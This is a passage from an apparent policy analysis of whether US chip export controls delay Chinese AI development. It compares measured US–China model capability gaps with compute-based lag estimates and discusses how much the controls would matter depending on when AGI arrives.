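The leading AI companies now publish less about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods from these companies now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and researchers elsewhere who discover them independently. A follower that relies on published work therefore gets the leader's methods late. Chinese companies still publish a good deal that American ones can use, which also works in the leader's favour.

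A model with published weights helps even more, because its users can skip pretraining. Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use in July 2023. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers adopted American open models widely, and that outsiders' best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the original developer's own in every size class, with the largest improvement in small models. Open software also helps companies short of inference capacity. The free program vLLM, for example, lets the same chips serve two to four times as many requests.

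It can be hard to separate these channels from the disputed kind of distillation. The American agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. A Chinese laboratory that has learned something from a closed American model can also pass it on by publishing its own weights. Just Security cites an analysis which found that other Chinese laboratories already pick up capabilities this way. Blocking a few companies' accounts or chip supply does little to stop this spread.

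## What the gap between American and Chinese models shows about delay so far

In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by two to eight months, depending on who measures the gap and on which tasks. Money, talent, distillation and smuggled chips also affect the gap, so it doesn't directly show how much the controls have delayed China. But unless Chinese developers would have been ahead without the controls, the delay can't be longer than the gap. The delay so far is probably between zero and about four months.

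### How large the gap is

Evaluators express the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on one scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newer Fable 5.2 scored 368.

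The gap looks small when measured just after a Chinese release and large when measured just before the next one. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, and it has grown by a day every day since. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and counting from then makes the gap 52 days. At that point K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's other index, the Intelligence Index. American companies then released new models, and by early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

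Other evaluators use narrower or harder tests. Barry, writing for Epoch AI, compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capability index in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests how well models carry out cyberattacks, compared Chinese models with earlier American ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

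CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and maths. It combines results with a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI finds the values that best fit the scores, assuming that:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

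A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On this scale, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had more than 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China.

| Evaluator | Chinese model | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Broad index | 2 months at release, 3 by December 2026 |
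| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Broad | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad | about 8 months |

Epoch AI's series covers a longer period, from 2023 to December 2025. Every model at the frontier of its index in those years was American, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. SPAR (2026), a research programme that compared 447 models, also found that the gap had narrowed substantially since 2023, though its size varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

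The trend since 2025 has been unclear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the average lag for open models on a broad index rising slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and has stayed roughly there.

### What the measurements miss

Several of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which isn't the same as comparing China with the United States. The best open models are Chinese, but companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also have models they don't publish. If one of those is better than K3.1 Pro, the national gap is shorter than Raschka's figure.

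Unreleased American models have the opposite effect. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 (the best publicly released model in the comparison) scored 41 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Comparing only public models would have shown an American lead of about 20 points instead of 36. Raschka likewise warns that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Leaving out private models is a serious problem in an argument about who builds AGI first, because the first AGI will exist inside a company before anyone else can test it.

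Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, on purpose or by training on text that contains the questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some never published, it was eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public maths test where GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

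CAISI has a stake in the result. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern with a different set of 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

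Chinese companies aren't unusual in reporting flattering scores. SPAR compared independent results with 194 scores that developers had published, and found that the developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. That comparison wouldn't reveal whether a model had been tuned to a public benchmark, because such a model will do well on it whoever runs the test.

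The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, according to scaling01. But it did much worse at long cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On ExploitBench, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did in about 20 of 41 cases.

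Later Chinese models have improved at this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and wants tighter controls, but here they concede how quickly a Chinese company caught up. Independent tests of GLM-5.3 suggest a similar gap.

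Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models are usually more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores (*My bets on open models mid 2026*). If he's right, the gap in scores understates the gap in usefulness. For work that takes many steps, or that developers haven't trained their models to do, six to eight months is probably a better estimate of the gap than three.

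### Why a gap is not a delay

The capability gap compares China with the United States. The delay compares China as it is with China as it would have been if it could buy any chip. If the American side would have progressed at the same speed either way:

**delay = gap with the controls − gap without them**

If Chinese models are seven months behind and would have been five months behind with unrestricted access to chips, the controls have delayed China by two months. If the controls also leave more chips for American companies, American models may improve faster, which would widen the gap without delaying China further.

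Nobody can observe the second gap in the formula. Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first rule took effect, so it offers no baseline from before the rule. Earlier data wouldn't settle the question either, because ChatGPT set off a rush into language models soon after the rule, which could also have changed the gap.

The closest thing to a comparison case is Amazon, which lags even though it can buy all the chips it wants. It is one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world, and on 1 December 2026 it released an open-weight model called Ergo. Raschka found that Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, almost three times as far behind as K3.1 Pro had been. This shows that a company can be about six months behind without any export controls, but not that chips are unimportant, because Amazon may have given Ergo little of its computing power.

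The formula still limits how long the delay can be. If the United States would have led even without the controls, the delay is shorter than the gap, so it is at most about eight months on CAISI's figure. With a gap of seven months, a twelve-month delay would mean that Chinese models would have been five months ahead without the controls, which few people on either side of the debate believe. If American companies' best private models are a further three months ahead, and Chinese companies have nothing similar in reserve, the limit rises from about eight months to eleven.

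### What else explains the gap

The United States was ahead before the controls began. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first rule. Attributing the whole gap to the controls therefore overstates the delay they caused.

Differences in money also make the delay caused by the controls look longer than it is. American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese ones even in an open market, because they have more capital and more paying customers. But the controls caused some of the difference in spending, since Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. Subtracting the whole difference would therefore make the delay look too short.

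Talent could bias the estimate in either direction. If American developers have better researchers or methods, part of the gap has nothing to do with chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of this to model design and training, and half to data. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier calculations, a fourfold disadvantage amounts to a delay of about five months, even without a chip shortage. Judging by DeepSeek-V3, Chinese methods have since improved a great deal. If Chinese researchers are now the better ones, their skill narrows the gap, which then understates the effect of the controls.

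Beijing's own limits on chip imports widen the gap as well, and they too make the American controls look more effective than they are.

Distillation and diverted chips narrow the gap. This doesn't distort an estimate of the delay so far, because Chinese developers did have access to both. But it makes today's gap a poor guide to what the controls would do if American companies could stop distillation and customs officers could stop smuggling. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of the combination of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

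Events in autumn 2026 provided a small test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Chinese companies released no flagship model for more than two months after K3, while American companies were strengthening their defences against distillation, and some people in China asked whether the country's models were finished. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) treats the subsequent release of K3.1 Pro as a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. Moonshot had already attributed K3's gains to its own design work, but it had reason to say so whether or not it was true, and it could have collected the data for K3.1 Pro before the defences improved. Two months is also an ordinary interval between flagship models. The episode makes it unlikely that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, though they may well depend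 on it in part.

Finally, chips last for years, and Chinese developers trained many of their models on A800s and H800s bought legally in 2022 and 2023. The gaps in 2024 and 2025 therefore partly reflect older, looser rules, and the present gap may understate the delay that present controls will cause.

### Whether the gap fits the shortage of chips

The lag formula in "How much a model's capability depends on computing power" turns a compute gap into months. Turned round, it gives the share of the leader's compute that a rival would need in order to trail by a given time T, in years:

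**f = g^(−T)**

Here *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The table uses *g* = 24, where compute grows fourfold and methods improve sixfold, and *g* = 6, where only methods improve.

| Capability gap | Share of the leader's compute, *g* = 24 | Share of the leader's compute, *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 59% | 74% |
| 3 months | 45% | 64% |
| 4 months | 35% | 55% |
| 6 months | 20% | 41% |
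| 7 months | 16% | 35% |
| 8 months | 12% | 30% |

If compute alone determined the gap, a three-month gap would mean that China had 45 to 64 percent as much compute as the United States. The estimates were lower, at 17 to 20 percent for the end of 2025 and about 11 percent for the end of 2026.

Uncounted chips are unlikely to explain this. To have 45 percent of the American total at the end of 2025, China would have needed about 6 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. That is twice the best estimate and well above 4.8 million, the upper end of ChinaTalk's range.

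How the gap is measured may explain much more. A gap of six to eight months corresponds to a share of 12 to 20 percent when *g* is 24, which is close to the estimates. If CAISI's tests are a better guide than the public benchmarks, the discrepancy in the comparison between countries mostly disappears. It returns if American training runs have stopped growing and *g* is closer to 6, because even an eight-month gap would then imply a share of 30 percent.

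Whichever tests are right, comparing individual companies again shows a conflict between the formula and the measured gap. Epoch AI's spending figures put Zhipu at less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, so the formula predicts that it would trail by about nine months or more. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier, which is the delay the formula predicts for a company with twice Zhipu's compute. Lambert found it "surprising" that the lead of closed models hadn't grown, given how much more compute their developers have.

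One reason is that the leaders use much of their extra compute to serve customers rather than train models. Another is that followers can borrow the leaders' methods and distil their models. Both reasons suggest that a compute shortage delays a follower less than the formula predicts.

However, the leaders' extra customers could become more valuable. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning on live user feedback as the first technical area that closed developers could clearly dominate. Serving those customers requires a lot of inference chips, so a chip shortage could start to limit capability more than it has so far.

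### What Chinese developers report

Chinese executives have repeatedly complained of too few chips. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans, not money. In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had used less training compute. A developer whose model is behind has a reason to blame its hardware, but DeepSeek is famous for needing little compute, so the admission also weakens its main selling point.

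In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said that American companies devoted huge amounts of compute to research on the next generation of models, while serving customers used up most of his team's compute. Lin was competing for chips inside Alibaba, so he had reason to stress the shortage. But his description matches the economic expectation that a shortage will hurt experiments before it hurts the final training run.

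Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had stockpiled enough advanced chips to train several more generations of models. In November he said that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. Lau wants to reassure shareholders, so his admission of a shortage is more convincing than his claim about the stockpile. Both statements can be true if Tencent had enough chips for training but too few to expand its services.

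A company's actions are better evidence of a shortage than its statements. Zhipu, as noted earlier, cut daily new subscriptions to its coding product to a fifth of their previous number, giving up revenue. Still, Zhipu gains something from a reputation for overwhelming demand. According to CAISI, the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, its market value had risen roughly tenfold by July, and it planned to raise more money in Shanghai. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it too said that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many customers it could serve with the Pro version.

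There is only one well-known case of a postponed Chinese model. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had put off R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. If the report was right, the controls delayed the model indirectly, since the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips to reduce dependence on American ones.

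The episode fits *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, where Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

Reports about the newest models suggest that Chinese labs can often get access to advanced chips despite the controls. In February 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the controls ban from China. The official worked for the government that enforces the controls and offered no public proof. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 according to scaling01,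 so Moonshot evidently had access to many chips.

The main report to the contrary came from Brookings, which said in February 2026 that Zhipu had built a strong coding model using only Chinese chips. The hardware matters because a small gap achieved with Blackwells shows that Chinese developers are getting around the controls, whereas if Zhipu achieved one with Huawei chips alone, the controls would do little to delay a rival even when they worked. There are more reports of Blackwells and rented chips, but none is well documented.

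### Large delay, small delay or none

If the controls had delayed China by a year or more, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as their developers' chips aged. This briefly seemed to be happening. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. But DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, K3 and K3.1 Pro all followed within a year.

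The earlier record doesn't support this hypothesis any better. In a composite of benchmark scores from SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. If the restrictions had already caused a large delay, China would have led by several months without them. It would be easier to argue that a large delay will come later, once enforcement improves and the compute gap has had time to take effect.

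The opposite hypothesis, that the controls have caused no delay, predicted that Chinese developers would keep pace and behave as if chips weren't a serious constraint. They did more or less keep pace. But they also turned away paying customers, rented data centres abroad and bought smuggled servers, which companies with enough chips wouldn't do. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the chip curbs led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology. The hypothesis could still be right if the shortage has harmed services and profits while barely affecting the best models. The published gaps can't rule this out, because they would look the same if China would have been six months behind without the controls.

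If the restrictions cause a delay of a few months, there should be a lasting gap, visible shortages, and Chinese models that stay close to the frontier without reaching it. All three have occurred, but this is a weak test because a gap of almost any length up to a year would have fit the prediction. The main reasons to believe in a small delay rather than none are the evidence that compute improves models and the signs that Chinese developers are short of it. The earlier calculation, which assumed that China would have had a quarter of the world's AI compute without the restrictions, gave a delay of a little over two months at the end of 2025 and about four at the end of 2026. Both figures are too high if the formula overstates how much time followers lose to a shortage.

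The next year should provide a harder test, because the compute gap grew from five- or six-fold to about nine-fold during 2026. The formula implies that the capability gap should grow by one or two months as developers train new models with the chips they now have. If Chinese models are as close to the frontier at the end of 2027 as they are now, on private as well as public tests, the case that chip controls delay them will be considerably weaker.

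## Whether the delay would come early enough to matter for AGI

The fifth premise is that the delay comes in time to change who builds AGI first. A new chip rule usually takes one to four years to weaken a rival's models, and China could be making AI chips in large numbers by the early 2030s. The controls are therefore most likely to matter if AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2033. Even then, they would probably delay China by months rather than years.

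### From a rule to a weaker model

A developer keeps the chips it already has when a new rule takes effect, and it first uses up its stockpile and the orders already on their way. Its next data centre is then smaller or slower than planned, so its researchers run fewer experiments and smaller training runs. The rule affects the models it releases only after that, by making them weaker or delaying them.

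| Step | Rough length |
|---|---|
| Using up stock and existing orders | up to 2 years |
| Buying and installing the next chips | 6–12 months |
| Experiments, training and release | 6–18 months |
| Total | 1 to 4½ years |

The second step takes longer if the developer has no building ready. But even the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

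After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the AI policy researchers Heim and Huang argued that it was too early to call the controls a failure. They said real restrictions began only in October 2023, when the United States stopped sales of the H800. Chinese developers were still using data centres built before that rule, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building sites for hundreds of thousands. In their view, the controls would be tested when the Chinese sites needed upgrading.

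Stockpiled chips no longer explain why Chinese models have kept up, though they were once a good explanation. Without a stockpile, the 2023 rule should have started to weaken Chinese models between late 2024 and mid-2026, and those models are still only two to eight months behind. But by ChinaTalk's count, the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese customers bought legally were equivalent to about 217,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the computing power available to Chinese developers at the end of 2025. Those developers have kept up mainly with chips that they bought from Huawei, smuggled in or rented abroad.

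Supporters of the controls can now say that effective limits began in November 2026, when the United States restricted remote access. This is reasonable, because rented chips made up about a third of the Chinese total. But the starting date has already moved from 2022 to 2023 and then to 2026, so it is worth settling in advance when the effect should appear. By the same arithmetic, it should appear in models released between late 2027 and spring 2029.

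Some effects could come sooner, since nobody can stockpile rented chips. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If its new models were still as close to the frontier on release as they are now, a twelve-month interval would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is already late. It attributes the delay to both the new rule and American companies' defences against distillation, so we can't tell from this case how much the chips alone matter.

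Controls on chipmaking equipment work more slowly. They reduce a factory's output only once it needs a machine it can't buy, and they affect AI developers only once those developers need the chips it would have made. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about five years from announcement to production. A new equipment rule would probably start to reduce China's chip output around 2030 and affect its models a year or two later. If AGI arrives this decade, the equipment controls that matter will be those already in place, above all the ban since 2019 on selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China.

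### Whether training runs will outgrow China's supply

CSIS argued that the controls would have little effect at first but a large one later. Concentrating chips in one leading developer would work for China for a while, but on current trends a single frontier model would need millions of GPUs by 2030, compared with about 25,000 for GPT-4. CSIS expected China's "scrappy patchwork approach" to fail at that point.

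This forecast depends on how fast training runs grow, and the evidence conflicts. The table shows the number of H100s needed for training runs of different sizes, assuming the chips operate at 40 percent of peak speed. The last column uses Epoch AI's limit for a worthwhile run.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | H100s for 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 32,500 | under 11,000 |
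| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 54,000 |
| Outside estimate for the largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 420,000 | 140,000 |
| Outside forecast for 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 6.5 million | 2.2 million |

The last two rows come from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong. If its forecast is right, CSIS's wall is only two years away. Chinese developers will have about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy all of them for more than four months. If frontier developers can instead stay near 10²⁶ FLOP, as Kaplan thinks possible, there is no wall. He also says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high, which is a reason to distrust the larger figures. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the slower growth in training runs. Few data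 centres were big enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and researchers had found other ways to improve their models. The shortage of big data centres is temporary, so the runs could start growing again.

China's data centres are big enough for the smaller training runs. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028. In theory, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks today. In 2028, it would need nine months to match the largest run that outsiders attribute to 2026. Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

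Chinese developers may already be training large models on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 such chips. If these were all Ascend 910Cs, the cluster would have about as much computing power as 38,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months.

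The limit is more likely to appear in a developer's total compute than in the size of its largest training run. Large sites let American companies do more runs as well as bigger ones. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month in December 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 works out to 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all Chinese developers had combined.

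### AGI in 2028, 2032 or 2040

Controls that take years to work may come too late if AGI is close. If AGI is far off, China has time to build its own chip industry. David Manheim makes a similar argument in *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. He argues that if AI takes off before 2028, new chip factories will come too late to matter. If AI advances gradually, the benefits will go to whichever countries use it best, and chips will be sold to whoever pays most for them.

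A commenter who works on chip export policy objected that there are many possibilities between these cases. He thought China was unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so the controls could matter a great deal until then. After further discussion of how quickly chip controls take effect, Manheim added a note to his post conceding that export controls probably would matter, though he still doubted that policies on where to build factories would.

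Rhodium Group projected the compute gap to 2030 under two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington would enforce the limits on smuggling and remote access and stop licensing H200s. The last two columns of the table below show the lag calculated with the formula, first assuming that effective compute grows 24-fold a year and then assuming that only methods improve, sixfold a year.

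| China's own chip production | Compute gap in 2030, looser policy | Compute gap in 2030, stricter policy | Lag added by the stricter policy, 24-fold growth | Lag added, 6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5-fold | 17-fold | 5 months | 8 months |
| Grows quickly | 3-fold | 5-fold | 2 months | 3 months |

China's own production matters about as much as American policy. A strict policy with fast growth in Chinese production leaves the same fivefold gap as a loose policy with slow growth.

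A delay of a few months can change who reaches AGI first only if the race is close. Suppose that under the looser policy the United States' expected lead would be four months, with a standard deviation of six months. If the lead is normally distributed, China would have a 25 percent chance of being first. A further delay of two months would reduce that chance to 16 percent, and one of five months to 7 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a modest delay can be worth having. If the United States were certain to be years ahead, the same delay would only lengthen its lead.

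**AGI in 2028.** The November 2026 rule would have had little more than a year to work. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the compute gap in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold, which would eventually add less than three months to China's lag. Models released in early 2028 would be delayed by only part of that, because their developers would have done much of the research on chips they already had. New equipment controls would have no effect. Tightening the rules now would therefore do little, though China would still be held back by its failure to get chips between 2023 and 2026. Even a delay of one or two months could be valuable if AI were by then improving itself very quickly.

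The date that matters may also be earlier than the arrival of AGI. If AI systems greatly speed up research from 2027 on, the side with more compute in 2027 gains the advantage, even if nobody calls the result AGI until 2030. Rules that take effect slowly would then be less useful than they seem when judged against the 2030 date.

If AGI arrived in 2032, the 2026 rule would already have affected every step, and equipment controls imposed in the next year or two would have begun to reduce China's chip supply. China's own production would still be limited. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 without foreign memory. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

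A slowdown in spending would strengthen the controls in this period. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that investors can't keep funding the present growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become an enormous commercial success. If both sides' compute stopped growing, better methods would take longer to overcome a given compute gap, as the last column of the table shows. But slower growth would also make it easier for Chinese factories to catch up.

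If AGI arrives in 2040, China will have had fourteen years to catch up, which is a long time for a country with its money and engineers. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030. Huawei plans to get around the lack of them by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which should first appear in its AI chips in 2030. The company says this will match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Companies often miss such targets, but Huawei could meet this one five years late and still be in time for 2040. If the compute gap had shrunk to twofold by then, China would trail by less than five months, even if compute had stopped growing. The controls would have caused only part of that lag, and they might even have helped China catch up.

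The case for the controls is therefore strongest if AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2033. The start of this range depends on how long chip rules take to have an effect, which is fairly well understood. The end is much less certain. One commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, sees a very serious chance of China overtaking the United States soon after 2030, because China may have EUV machines by then and won't face the power shortages that the United States will. The commenter who answered Manheim put the date at least five years later.

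### Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Opponents often say that the controls give China the reason it needed to make its own chips. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US export controls on AI and semiconductors* concludes that the controls would be counterproductive if AI develops slowly enough for China to become self-sufficient.

China wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the government launched its most ambitious chip programme in 2014 and 2015 and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. Its target was for Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent. Apart from factories and money, another difficulty was that Chinese customers preferred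 foreign chips, which were better.

The controls made those customers more willing to buy from Chinese suppliers, because a company that might lose access to Nvidia's chips has a reason to accept Huawei's. Chinese toolmakers supplied 10 to 15 percent of China's chipmaking equipment before the controls and 35 percent in 2025. The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic chips will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026. CSIS credits the controls with this shift, and they probably caused much of it. But much of the new equipment makes older kinds of chip, and a larger domestic share of a market that is short of chips doesn't mean that China has more computing power.

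Beijing might have favoured Huawei even without export controls. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) compares Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia's chips with its treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s, China refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, although its own network, UnionPay, was worse. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction there only in 2024, by which time UnionPay was just as good. No American export control prompted this. But Brookings also thinks that Washington's repeated changes to the H20 rules taught Beijing not to depend on American chips, a lesson that does come from the controls.

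Selling China more chips wouldn't necessarily make it stop building its own chip industry. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing wants both access to American chips and an industry of its own. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. The executive had an interest in getting the chips, just as Chinese officials have an interest in calling the controls futile.

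Withholding chips could speed up China's own chip production, and a rough calculation shows when that gain would outweigh the loss. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Suppose that refusing to sell them puts Huawei's production a year ahead. If output then grows fourfold a year, from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to about 15 million in 2030, the extra year accounts for about 750,000 of the 2028 output and 11 million of the 2030 output. Withholding the chips would then leave China worse off if AGI arrives in 2028 but better off if it arrives in the early 2030s.

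But a whole year is a generous estimate, because Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of memory, which more customers wouldn't fix. More customers do bring revenue and help Huawei improve its software, since developers who have to use its chips report the faults they find. Controls on equipment and memory instead limit how many good chips Huawei can make, however many customers it has. The worst combination for the United States would be to ban chip sales while still selling China the machines to make its own chips. The self-sufficiency argument is therefore a reason to prefer equipment controls to chip controls if AGI is more than about five years away.

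### Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead

If the United States had the lead that Anthropic wants by 2028, China would not have models as good as the best American ones of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. This is a forecast of what could happen if Washington stopped chip smuggling, remote access to chips and the sale of chipmaking tools, and if American companies also stopped Chinese developers from distilling their models. If Washington does none of this, Anthropic expects Chinese models to stay within a few months of American ones.

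Chips alone probably wouldn't produce such a lead. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, a 12-month lag requires a 24-fold compute gap, and a 24-month lag requires a 576-fold gap. Rhodium's strict scenario has a 12-fold gap in 2027, which gives a lag of about 9 months. China's methods would also have to be about half a year behind for the lag to exceed 12 months, and two years behind for it to approach 24. This is why distillation and secrecy matter so much to the forecast. The same 12-fold gap would give a lag of nearly 17 months if compute stopped growing, but Anthropic expects compute to grow rapidly.

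The forecast also leaves little time for the gap to grow. It can't grow by more than one month per month unless the rival's models get worse. If Chinese models are eight months behind in December 2026, they will be 12 months behind at the end of 2028 if they make 20 months' worth of American progress in those two years, and 24 months behind if they make only 8 months' worth. The lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible if the new rule holds. The upper end would require Chinese progress to slow to a third of the American rate. A chip shortage of the expected size wouldn't slow it that much, but AI-run research could create that difference if it took off in the United States first.

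Other forecasts are more modest, including Ahmed's of up to nine months. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that CNBC expects the gap to widen through 2027. CNAS (2025) had already predicted in July 2025 that the gap should widen as the controls took hold, but it has not clearly widened since.

### Shortages that slow the use of AI

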